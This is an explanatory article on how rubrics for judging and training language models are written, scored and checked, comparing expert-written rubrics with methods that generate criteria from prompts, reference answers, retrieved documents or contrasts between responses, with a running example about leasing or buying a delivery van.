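# How Rubrics for Evaluating Language Models Are Built: Inputs, Quality Control, Forms and Adaptation

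## What a rubric is and how it yields a score

In research on large language models, a rubric is a set of explicit criteria for judging a response to a prompt, usually with a weight on each criterion showing its importance. A judge, most often another language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a simple formula combines the verdicts into one score. Researchers use these scores to compare models on tasks without an answer key, such as medical advice or legal analysis, and increasingly to train models on those tasks. Experts wrote many of the best-known rubrics by hand. Because this is slow and costly, researchers since 2025 have proposed many ways to have a language model, called the rubric generator, write the criteria.

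The word "rubric" comes from the red letters with which monks opened each section of a manuscript. In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics*, a 1997 article for the educators' association ASCD, the education researcher James Popham recalls that specialists who scored students' essays had adopted the word for their scoring rules a couple of decades earlier. A classroom rubric normally describes several levels of quality for each criterion. Many rubrics for language models allow only a yes or no for each criterion, and these are commonly called "checklists", according to *The Rules of the Game*, a survey of the field by Liu, Jin and colleagues.

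Popham disliked rubrics that fit only a single task because teachers cannot teach from them, though he granted that they speed up scoring and help scorers agree. Rubrics for language models are used mainly for scoring, so much of the recent work uses instance-specific rubrics, each written for one prompt.

### From verdicts to a number

Suppose the owner of a small business asks a chatbot whether to lease or buy a delivery van. A rubric for that question might have four criteria, and a judge might return these verdicts on one response:

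| Criterion | Weight | Does the response meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the total cost of leasing and buying over the years the owner expects to keep the van | 5 | Yes |
| Explains how the tax treatment of a lease differs from that of a purchase | 3 | No |
| Mentions that leases often limit mileage | 1 | Yes |
| Claims that leasing is always cheaper for a business | −3 | Yes (penalty) |

Write *w* for a criterion's weight and *v* for the verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The normalised score is then

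score = (sum of *w* × *v* over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

and the van response gets (5 + 1 − 3) / (5 + 3 + 1) = 3/9, or 0.33. A response that meets all three positive criteria and avoids the false claim gets 1, however many criteria the rubric has, so scores for different prompts share a scale. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, use this formula, which they took from OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench.

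The score can be negative. A response that makes the false claim about leasing and says nothing useful gets −3/9. Akyürek and colleagues average the scores over all prompts, then raise the average to zero if it is negative. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring, instead clips each response's score to the range from 0 to 1, so the misleading answer about the van gets the same score as an empty response.

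Papers also differ in the denominator. Liu and colleagues' general formula divides by the sum of all the weights. With the van rubric that sum is 6, so a flawless response would score 9/6. Dividing by all the weights is safe only when none of them is negative. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) meets this condition by wording every pitfall as something the response avoids. If the van rubric's pitfall is reworded this way ("does not claim that leasing is always cheaper", weight 3), the same response scores 6/12, or 0.5, instead of 0.33. A blank page would score 3/12 because it makes no false claims. Two papers can therefore report different scores for identical answers and verdicts. Verdicts can also be combined in other ways, such as giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single number.

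### Rubrics, plain grades and reward models

A judge model can also grade without a rubric. Asked to mark the van answer out of ten, it might give a 6, but a reader couldn't tell from the score whether the missing tax advice or the false claim cost the answer marks. Another judge may also apply a different standard. Liu and colleagues distinguish the rubric, which is the standard, from the judge that applies it.

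A reward model is a neural network that learns to score responses, typically from preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with the better one labeled). Its standard of quality is encoded in its parameters, so nobody can read the criteria one by one or remove one that turns out to be wrong. Gunjal and colleagues add that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to rely on surface features such as length.

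The same group compared training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rubrics and with a judge's marks from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, the best rubric variant did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than the version trained on marks. HealthBench also uses rubrics for scoring, which may favour a model trained on them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was at most 7%.

A judge can still be unreliable when the criteria are written down. Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that an impression on one point is less likely to affect the next. But when they had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' chemistry answers without worked examples, its verdicts matched the human graders' in only 639 of 819 cases (78%). On reports by AI research assistants, two judge models agreed with each other on about the same share of criteria. A rubric ties each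 such error to a particular criterion, where someone can find it.

### Rubrics written by experts

Rubrics written by experts are the baseline that automatic methods try to match, and HealthBench is the usual example. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conversations are largely model-generated. The median conversation has 11 criteria, with positive points for desirable content and negative points for undesirable content. GPT-4.1 acts as the judge.

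Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reuses HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. For 3,474 summaries, it reports that 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria were specific to the conversation and 12,218 described content to avoid. Penalties therefore made up about 30% of the expert baseline in that subset.

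Physicians do not always agree on how to apply the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had judged the same response against the same consensus criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%; the rest depended on the particular case. The study covers how physicians grade responses and does not show how far they would agree on which criteria to write. Because physicians sometimes disagree when grading, no generated rubric should be expected to reproduce a single expert verdict on every item.

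For PRBench, 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question. For each criterion, the writer first picked one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level's part of the −10 to 10 scale. A second expert reviewed and edited the work. Finally, independent experts judged whether each criterion was justified, and accepted 93.9%.

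*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, based on the scores a rubric produces. Clinicians compared several AI-written notes on the same patient visit, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. A model judge then scored both notes with it three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score exceeded the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. It seems that expertise alone does not guarantee a rubric that a model can apply as its author intended.

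Writing rubrics by hand takes a lot of expert time. For ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria per case, a physician spent about 8 hours writing an easy case and 16 writing a hard one, or nearly 30,000 hours in total before review. Shah and colleagues estimate that a model-written rubric costs roughly a thousandth as much as one written by a clinician. Savings on that scale explain most of the interest in automation.

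### From a score to a training signal

Rubric scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, often through an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model in training, called the policy, writes a group of responses to each prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and the judge scores them all with the same rubric. As *F-GRPO* (2026) explains, the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. The result, called the advantage, determines whether the update makes that response more or less likely. If four answers to the van question score 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If all four score 0.67, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The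 same happens if all four score 1, because only the spread within the group matters, as *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) stresses. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that such groups become more common as training proceeds, because there are more and more prompts for which every response gets a top score.

### What makes a good rubric

If every response in a group meets a criterion, the criterion adds the same amount to every score, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean. "Mentions both leasing and buying" is a reasonable criterion for an answer about the van, but it will rarely change the policy because nearly every response will meet it. A criterion's usefulness therefore depends partly on the responses it has to separate, and one that helps train a weak model may have no effect on a strong one.

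Discrimination of this kind is one of several requirements that Liu and colleagues list, and the van question can illustrate the main ones:

| Requirement | How a van rubric might fail it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination: better responses meet the criterion more often than worse ones | "Mentions both leasing and buying", which nearly every response does |
| Coverage: the criteria span what matters for the task | No criterion on tax |
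| Atomic, checkable items: one point each, which a judge can decide from the text | "Gives sound and well-explained advice on cost and tax" |
| Right direction: the points go to what is actually better | "Opens with a firm recommendation", if careful responses ask about mileage and cash first |
| Little redundancy: no two criteria count the same thing | "Mentions mileage limits" beside "Warns about charges for exceeding the mileage limit" |

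A criterion is misaligned if worse responses meet it more often than better ones, as with the firm recommendation in the table. This does more harm than an idle criterion because it raises the scores of worse responses relative to better ones.

Human writers follow much the same rules. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that its annotators wrote criteria that were atomic, objective, free of overlap and jointly complete. Akyürek and colleagues had their experts follow those rules too, and add that a criterion should contain all the information needed to apply it. For example, "Gives the correct mileage limit" should state the limit, so that the judge only has to compare the response with it. Another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), describes an atomic criterion as one where the judge answers "whether"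 and never "how much".

These requirements conflict. Splitting a broad criterion into atomic ones tends to produce correlated items, and adding items for coverage can obscure the important ones. In a pilot for ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues found that too few criteria missed the core of a case and too many spread the score over minor details, so they settled on 30 per case. When other physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, their answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. A rubric with wide coverage can evidently include far more than a competent professional would write, so a low score does not necessarily mean a poor answer.

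### Four questions for comparing methods

Methods for generating rubrics differ in many details, but four questions bring out most of what matters:

- **What goes into the generator?** This input, the conditioning signal, may be the van question alone. It may also include a reference answer, such as one from an accountant, or documents on leasing, or a preference pair. Some methods add rollouts, which are responses sampled from the policy during training.
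- **Who or what checks the criteria?** Some methods use the generator's first draft as it stands. Others try the criteria on sample responses and drop or rewrite those that fail.
- **What form do the criteria take?** They may be yes/no items or graded scales, with or without penalties, for one prompt or for a whole family of prompts.
- **Does the rubric change?** A static rubric is fixed before training or evaluation begins. Under online adaptation, criteria come, go or change weight while the work is under way.

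Liu and colleagues see a progression in the field, from generators that are given only the prompt and are not checked to ones that are given fresh rollouts and are checked continually. Because richer input and more checking have tended to come together, a newer method's better result does not by itself show which of the two produced it.

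## Writing criteria from the task, a reference answer or retrieved evidence

A rubric generator can write more specific criteria when it has more specific material to work from. For the van question, each of these inputs could plausibly lead to a different criterion:

| What the generator has | A criterion it might write |
|---|---|
| The prompt only | Compares leasing with buying for a small business |
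| The prompt and several weak answers | Does not assume that the owner can pay for the van in cash |
| An accountant's answer | Subtracts the van's expected resale value from the cost of buying |
| Expert rubrics for questions about leasing cars and machinery | Asks how many miles a year the van will cover |
| Leasing contracts and tax guidance | States the charge for each mile above the contract's limit |

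The boundaries are loose, since a strong model could bring up resale value without help. But no model can reliably state the mileage charge in a contract it hasn't read.

### The prompt alone

The simplest method gives a model the prompt and asks for a list of yes/no checks that a good response should pass. The usual early example is TICK, a 2024 method by Cook and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues describe as extracting a flat checklist from the user's instruction. Extraction works well when the instruction already lists its requirements. "Describe this van in 200 words, in Spanish, and mention the warranty" becomes three or four checks that cover every requirement. The leasing question lists no requirements, so nearly every criterion beyond "compares leasing with buying" has to come from the model's training.

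*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a test of this direct method against a variant with more input. In the variant, four small models first answer the instruction. A much larger model then reads their answers and lists the ways in which a response could fail, with an importance weight from 0 to 100 for each item. The researchers compared the two methods by hand on 50 instructions, and GPT-4o compared them on 500:

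| Rated by | Method | Naturalness | Objectivity | Comprehensiveness | Atomicity | Preferred overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Direct | 94.9 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 |
| Researchers | From responses | 93.9 | 91.9 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 88.0 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 98.6 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | From responses | 85.1 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 99.0 | 51.2 |

Direct extraction scores slightly higher on naturalness, which measures whether the instruction implies the checklist's items. This is expected, since the method stays close to the prompt's wording. Checklists written from responses are more objective and more atomic, and both the researchers and GPT-4o preferred them overall. The size of their advantage is uncertain, because the jump in atomicity from 68 to 90 appears only in the researchers' ratings, and the two sets of ratings differ on which method covers more.

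The paper then trains a model on these lists, a procedure it calls Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each of 130,000 instructions from real users. A judge scores both responses on every item, with help from a small program for items that code can check, such as the number of commas. The higher-scoring response is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The model then trains on the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Every checklist also has one fixed item about answering directly and in a suitable tone, added because early models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

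With checklists written from responses, the policy improved on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, the share of responses that satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%, and on InFoBench the share of requirements met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Off-the-shelf reward models gave mixed results. Skywork, for example, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for RLCF, but lowered the FollowBench score to 69.5%. Direct checklists matched those written from responses on InFoBench (84.3%) but reached only 72.8% on FollowBench. On IFEval, a test of formatting instructions, they lowered the policy's score under the strictest scoring from 72.5% to 69.5%.

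Surveys tend to classify RLCF as a prompt-only method. Liu and colleagues list its input as "Query only", and Chen and colleagues group it with TICK. This classification is accurate only for RLCF's direct variant. The headline results come from checklists whose generator had also read responses from four models, so they are weak evidence for writing rubrics from the prompt alone. The direct variant's results are the relevant evidence, but they are mixed. Chen and colleagues also point out that a poor rubric can lower a judge's accuracy.

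### A reference answer

A reference answer shows the generator what a good response contains. Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), by Gunjal and colleagues, uses reference answers to generate about 20,000 rubrics each for medical and science questions. The generator (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) receives a question and its reference answer and is prompted to write 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion has a title of two to four words, a weight, and a one-sentence description that a non-expert can apply without looking anything up.

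The generator also assigns each criterion a category and a weight. *Essential* criteria (weight 5) cover facts and safety checks that a valid response must satisfy. *Important* criteria (3 or 4) cover key reasoning and completeness, and *Optional* criteria (1 or 2) cover style and extra depth. *Pitfall* criteria (−1 or −2) describe common mistakes and omissions. If an accountant answers by calculating the cost of the van over five years, the generator might make resale value Essential and list "compares only the monthly payments" as a Pitfall. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum, and are used in training without a separate check.

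To measure what the reference adds, the same group trained Qwen2.5-7B with several signals on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric conditions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single grade. A later section compares this way of scoring with another.

| Training signal | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
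| Judge's grade from 1 to 10, with the reference for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written with the reference | 35.9% |

Plain grading gained almost 8 points when the judge could compare each response with the reference. A rubric written without the reference did only 0.3 points better than that, though Gunjal and colleagues describe the lead as significant. Using the reference to write the rubric added about 4 points more, so neither the rubric format nor the reference accounts for the whole gain. Imitating expert answers gave the worst result, which suggests that in this experiment a good answer was more useful as a source of criteria than as a text to copy.

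The generated rubrics lead the physicians' rubrics by only 1.1 points, and Gunjal and colleagues call the two comparable. Even a tie would be notable, because HealthBench's physicians also wrote the rubrics used in the test.

A better rubric generator makes up part of the difference. When six models wrote rubrics without references, the policies trained with those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, and GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score. Size mattered little among the open models. Rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, and those from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.1%.

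References also helped judges pick the better of two HealthBench answers. However, the answer counted as better in each pair was the one clinicians had approved. That answer was probably also the reference used to write the rubric, so the test favours reference-based rubrics.

The main drawback of using a reference is that one answer's approach can become the standard. In a published medical example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of amount), then recommends about 150 mEq as a cautious start. The rubric makes the 150 mEq figure an Essential criterion, with the same weight as using the right formula. A response that recommended a different cautious dose, or one adjusted to repeated blood tests, could lose those points however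 well it justified the choice. Similarly, in the van question, if the accountant recommends buying because most owners keep a van for ten years, "recommends buying" may become an Essential criterion, and a response that makes a sound case for leasing would fail it.

A reference answer can also contain too little information to help. In one published science example, the reference is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Six of the seven criteria cover points that the sentence doesn't mention, so they must come from the question and the generator's own knowledge. The question mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and one criterion, with weight 4, repeats the term by giving credit for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility.

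The pitfalls in the same two examples are worded in opposite ways, though both have weight −1. The medical pitfall describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of correcting too fast, while the science pitfall describes good behaviour, that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about ionic compounds. Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls positively, but one of these two counts the wrong way when read literally, whichever sign a scorer uses. Even a simple check of the drafts might have caught this inconsistency.

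### Rubrics for similar prompts

An organisation that already has expert rubrics can use them as examples for new ones. For each new HealthBench prompt, *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) finds the 20 most similar prompts that have physician-written rubrics and passes them, with their rubrics, to the generator, Qwen3-14B. For the van question, the equivalent would be rubrics for questions about leasing a car or a forklift. These would show which points experts look for and how much detail a criterion needs, though they would contain few facts about vans.

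Dhole and Agichtein compared the generated criteria with the physicians', counting two criteria as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the prompt alone, 56.4% of the physicians' criteria had no match in the generated rubric. With retrieved examples, 41.2% had no match. The share of generated criteria with no match among the physicians' also fell, from 55.7% to 41.6%. They call these unmatched generated criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a criterion can be good even if the physicians did not write it.

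The gain in coverage came with more repetition. At a lower threshold of 0.1, the share of criterion pairs that overlapped rose from 48.5% to 66.3%. One test prompt came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. With the prompt alone, the generator wrote safe but general criteria about urgency and transfer. With retrieved rubrics, it added practical ones, such as monitoring the mother and baby while waiting for transport. But it also wrote one criterion that awards 10 points for stressing the need for transfer and another that deducts 10 for failing to stress it, so a response that omits this loses out twice.

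Better coverage also brings the resulting scores closer to those from human rubrics, though by less than the headline figures suggest. On 300 prompts, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 with the prompt alone and 0.55 with retrieved examples, but the generator's reasoning mode was on in the first run and off in the second. With reasoning on throughout, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.47 with randomly chosen examples and to 0.50 with similar ones, so more than half of the improvement came from having any examples at all rather than from their similarity.

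### Criteria from documents

Documents can supply the facts that a correct response should contain. Survey articles are a convenient source because experts have already decided what matters in a field when writing them. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys to build 21,400 research questions with 160,000 criteria across 75 fields. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, turns a section of a survey into a question and a reference answer, then writes one list of criteria from both and another from the question alone. The final rubric keeps the eight most important items from the two lists after removing duplicates, and about 61% of these items come from the survey-based list.

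Thirty-one annotators, nearly all PhD students, judged the rubric items in their own fields. The source made little difference to how important the items seemed, and annotators thought 84% to 86% of items in every version of the rubric deserved at least a sentence in an answer. Error rates differed more, with the prompt-only rubrics having the highest share of vacuous, wrong or unclear items, at 11%, partly because they referred to papers that do not exist. For the final rubrics, Yifei and colleagues removed any item whose paper they could not match on Google Scholar.

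They also tested whether the rubrics helped a judge choose between two answers. GPT-based judges agreed with the experts 71% of the time without a rubric and 74% when they combined their own verdict with a rubric score. Two experts agreed with each other 84% of the time, so adding the rubric score closed about a quarter of the gap between the judges' agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other.

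A survey is one group's account of a field. The highest-ranked system fully met fewer than 11% of the criteria that require citing a particular paper. Some of these failures are real shortcomings, but a response can also lose points for citing a different paper that supports the same claim.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, avoid relying on one document by searching until they find nothing new. Their pipeline, which supplies criteria for a small judge model named Search-Gen-V, works as follows:

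1. It retrieves short passages for the question.
2. For each passage, a model rewrites the question by swapping in a related term or changing a condition such as the date or place, and the pipeline searches again. "Lease or buy a delivery van" might become "early termination charges on commercial vehicle leases".
3. A branch of the search ends when it yields no new passages or only questions similar to earlier ones.
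4. A model extracts "nuggets", factual statements of about 10 to 20 words that help answer the question. It drops those with no firm connection to the question and merges near-duplicates.
5. Each remaining nugget becomes a criterion, either "vital" (weight 1) or "okay" (weight 0.5).

Such criteria are easy to check, because the judge only has to decide whether the response contains a stated fact. But the search takes one to two hours per question on average. The rubric also leaves out anything not stated in the passages, such as whether the advice suits this owner's finances. And because every nugget adds points, a response loses no points for a false claim.

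Across 119 long answers from research systems, nugget-based scores correlated at 0.7 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades for comprehensiveness, which suggests that the nuggets capture coverage reasonably well. Ma and colleagues did not use the rubrics to train a policy, so the rubrics' effect on training is unknown.

Both of these methods start with a question or a text and search from there. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead collects the evidence first and writes the question to fit it. A model starts with a seed topic, such as vehicle leasing, proposes increasingly narrow sub-questions, and keeps only those that retrieved documents can answer. The result is an "evidence tree" three levels deep with about 39 end points, or leaves. A model then picks about five leaves, merges them into one research question, and writes criteria from the same leaves. The average rubric has seven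 criteria. About 58% of criteria check facts against supporting passages, and the rest check reasoning, such as whether the report compares two options. GPT-5.1 reviewed each question together with its rubric, revising 91.5% of these pairs and rejecting 7.9%.

Because the question and the rubric come from the same source, the criteria cover what the question asks and the documents can answer. However, the method cannot be used to write a rubric for a question that someone has already asked. A developer can use it to create training tasks, but not to grade answers to the van owner's question.

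Zhu and colleagues then kept the training questions fixed and changed only how the rubrics were made. These are the average scores of the trained policies on three benchmarks of research reports:

| Source of the rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, not revised | 65.6 |
| Prompt alone | 64.8 |
| Passages retrieved with the prompt | 63.3 |

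Rubrics based on ordinary search did worse than rubrics written without documents. Perhaps a handful of passages draws the criteria toward the topics they discuss. The tree-based rubrics have an advantage in this comparison because the questions came from the trees. Without revision, they lead the prompt-only rubrics by just 0.8 points.

The tree's advantage is clearer in a more direct test. For each of 750 questions, the researchers changed three to five facts in a report, such as names and dates, and checked whether the rubric gave the original a higher score. Tree rubrics did so in 93.9% of cases and search-based ones in 86.8%. Criteria tied to particular passages should catch altered facts better than other flaws, so the result may not extend to judging depth or clarity.

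The final policy scored 68.3 on average, compared with 68.2 for DR Tulu, a research agent whose training starts from search-based rubrics and later changes them. The policy needed about 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 9,700 for DR Tulu. The two were trained on different questions, so the rubrics alone may not explain the difference in GPU-hours.

### When the source is wrong or out of date

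A generator that works from a source will usually copy the source's errors. Suppose a 2018 tax guide gives a deduction amount that has since changed, and the van rubric includes "states that the owner can deduct" the old amount. The criterion then fails a response with the current figure and passes one with the old figure. This misaligned criterion gives the judge no sign of the error, because a self-contained criterion includes the supposedly correct answer.

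Ma and colleagues try to prevent this by checking dates. In their example, a search for the iPhone 17 Pro's camera in a collection of web pages older than the phone would return pages about earlier models, which look relevant but are wrong. Their pipeline therefore discards passages that do not fit the period the question states or implies. Yifei and colleagues give each question a cut-off date taken from its survey, so that an answer does not have to include later research. Neither measure helps with a source that was wrong when it was written.

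Half of the material for DeepRubric's trees comes from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. GPT-5.1 checks whether the evidence supports each criterion, but an outdated criterion can pass this check if the evidence is outdated too. Training would not expose the problem either, because the policy searches the same copy. The trained model still did well on benchmarks with live web search, which suggests that it mostly learned how to research and write a report. Outdated criteria would be a bigger problem for anyone using the same rubrics to grade answers about current events.

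A more specific source therefore changes the kind of errors a rubric generator makes, as well as how many. With only the prompt, a generator tends to write criteria too general to separate good responses from bad ones. If it also has a faulty reference answer or document, it can write a precise criterion that favours the worse response, and the precision makes the error harder to notice.

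## Deriving criteria from differences between responses

To write criteria that separate better responses from worse ones, a generator needs information about where actual responses fall short, which neither a reference answer nor a document provides. Suppose two chatbots answer the van question. Both compare leasing with buying and mention mileage limits. Response A also subtracts the van's likely resale value from the cost of buying, while response B compares only the monthly payments. An accountant prefers A. A generator given both responses can skip what they share and write the criterion "subtracts the expected resale value from the cost of buying", which only A meets.

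But the accountant gives no reason for preferring A. If A also contains a table, "presents the costs in a table" separates the two responses just as well as the criterion about resale value. Methods that derive criteria from contrasts differ mainly in how they try to get the one about resale value and avoid the one about the table.

### OpenRubrics: general principles from ranked responses

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, used contrasts to build a large dataset of prompts and rubrics. Their generator, GPT-4.1-Mini, receives a prompt with either a list of responses ranked from best to worst or a single preference pair. It then follows three steps:

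1. It lists the explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit. These become "hard rules".
2. It notes the concrete differences that make the higher-ranked responses better.
3. It restates each difference as a general "principle", leaving out all names, numbers and facts that belong to the topic.

The third step removes much of the detail found by contrasting the responses. A criterion about the van's resale value would break the rules, so the generator might instead write "accounts for all the main costs when comparing options". This applies to more responses, but the judge now has to infer that resale value is a main cost. In one published example, the prompt asks for a vivid character description, and the principles include "maintain a consistent tone" and "avoid unnecessary elaboration", which would suit almost any writing task.

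The rubric then goes through preference-consistency filtering. A judge reads the rubric alongside each pair of responses from the list and picks the better response. The rubric stays if the judge agrees with the existing label on at least half of the pairs, and only the pairs it gets right enter the dataset. When there is only one pair, the judge has to get it right, but a judge that ignored the rubric and picked at random would still let half of all rubrics through.

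Many of the labels that the paper describes as human preferences come from software. For the medical and science prompts, two reward models ranked responses from four small language models. For one set of instruction-following prompts, programs checked whether each response followed the instructions. A rubric that agrees with a reward model's ranking may simply express that model's biases as criteria.

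The group then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the dataset, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and the other to judge responses with that rubric. Together they form Rubric-RM, which averaged 70.1% on ten sets of response pairs, compared with 61.7% for the best 7-billion-parameter reward model. A majority vote of five judgments raised the average to 73.0%.

An untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics and judged with them averaged 57.7%, 12.4 points below the trained system. *OpenRubrics* credits the difference to the contrasts and the filter, but the training also passed on the abilities of larger models. GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, listed in the paper's settings as the dataset's rubric writer and judge, averaged 71.3% in the same roles on the test pairs. No experiment removes only the contrasts or only the filter, so the contribution of each is unknown.

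Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on IFEval rose from 77.3% to 79.5% when it was trained on pairs chosen with Rubric-RM, compared with 78.6% for the checklist method RLCF. On InFoBench, however, Rubric-RM's score of 83.0% was about a point below RLCF's.

### CDRRM: profile each response, then compare

A generator that does everything in one step tends to write too many criteria. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found that most rubrics in existing datasets have at least seven. When they removed a few at random and retrained a reward model, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points. Their own method therefore splits the work:

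1. A large model, Qwen3-235B, profiles each response separately. It chooses the relevant dimensions from a list that includes factual accuracy, completeness and format. Each finding needs a verdict, a quotation from the response and a link to something the prompt asks for.
2. The model compares the two profiles and writes as few hard rules as it can to separate the responses. It adds broader principles only if the rules are not enough.
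3. A judge applies the rubric to the same pair, and the rubric stays only if the judge picks the response that the label marks as better.

In the van example, the profile of response B could include the response's monthly figures as evidence that the response leaves out other costs. A finding about the missing table would be harder to justify, because the owner never asked for one.

The group trained a Qwen3-8B generator on 3,000 pairs taken from the OpenRubrics data. An ordinary Qwen3-8B judge then used its rubrics on three benchmarks of response pairs:

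| What the judge uses | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubric written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Rubric written from profiles | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The profiles help most on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle errors and is unaffected by length and style. With 14-billion-parameter models and a fine-tuned judge, the average rises to 88.3%, 4.8 points above the best earlier rubric-based model.

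The score without a rubric may be unusually low because the prompt that CDRRM gives its judge switches off the model's reasoning mode. With reasoning on and no rubric, the same Qwen3-8B scored 86.9% on RM-Bench in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), slightly more than it did with CDRRM's rubrics. Some of the benefit of CDRRM's rubrics may therefore come from supplying an analysis that a reasoning judge would do anyway.

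### What the consistency check can show

OpenRubrics and CDRRM both test a rubric on the pairs it was written from, so a rubric that passes may not work on other pairs. For example, "Presents the costs in a table" passes if only the preferred response has a table. A rubric may also pass because the judge would have picked the preferred response without it. In CDRRM's experiments, the judge picked the right response about three times in four with no rubric.

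The benchmark results are better evidence because the pairs are new, but they test the two systems differently. Rubric-RM writes its rubric before seeing either response, so it cannot tailor the rubric to them. CDRRM's generator reads both responses, without labels, and writes a new rubric for each pair. Its score shows that it can identify important differences in a new pair, but not that the rubric would work on a third response to the same prompt, which training a policy with it would require.

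Auto-Rubric, a method from Xie and colleagues, turns criteria from individual pairs of responses into one general rubric for all prompts. A model proposes a rubric for each pair, and a judge uses it to choose between the two responses. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model revises the rubric, up to ten times. On pairs labeled by people, the judge chose correctly 86.1% of the time with the initial rubric for each pair and 95.8% after revision. On pairs labeled by GPT-4, the figure rose from 93.9% to 99.2%.

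The next stage compresses the pool of criteria. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. The algorithm then adds criteria one at a time, choosing whichever most increases a quantity called the coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE ÷ (ε²n))

Here *E* holds the vectors of the *n* criteria chosen so far, *I* is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The rate grows with the volume the vectors span. With vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, a single criterion has a rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves it at 0.80, while adding a criterion whose vector is at right angles to the first raises it to 1.10. The process stopped after 70 pairs, when new criteria no longer increased the rate. A model then grouped the roughly 60 remaining criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy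 and clarity.

When used alone on held-out pairs, each of the five headings agreed with the label in only 59% to 68% of the cases where it favoured one response. The drop from 95.8% overstates the loss from moving to new pairs, because it also reflects the change from a complete rubric for one pair to a single general heading. Still, a near-perfect score on the original pairs does not guarantee a similar score on new ones.

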